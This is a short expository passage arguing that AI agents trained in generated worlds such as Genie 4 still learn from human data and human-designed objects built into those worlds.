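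Even if a later generator could keep a world consistent for years, an agent trained in it would still depend on human data. Such models learn from huge collections of recordings of people and real places, and Google DeepMind also uses Gemini models to keep Genie 4's worlds realistic and coherent. A generated kitchen has cupboards, handles and cups because people designed those things and filmed them. An agent that started from random weights and never read a word would still be learning from human ideas built into its world.
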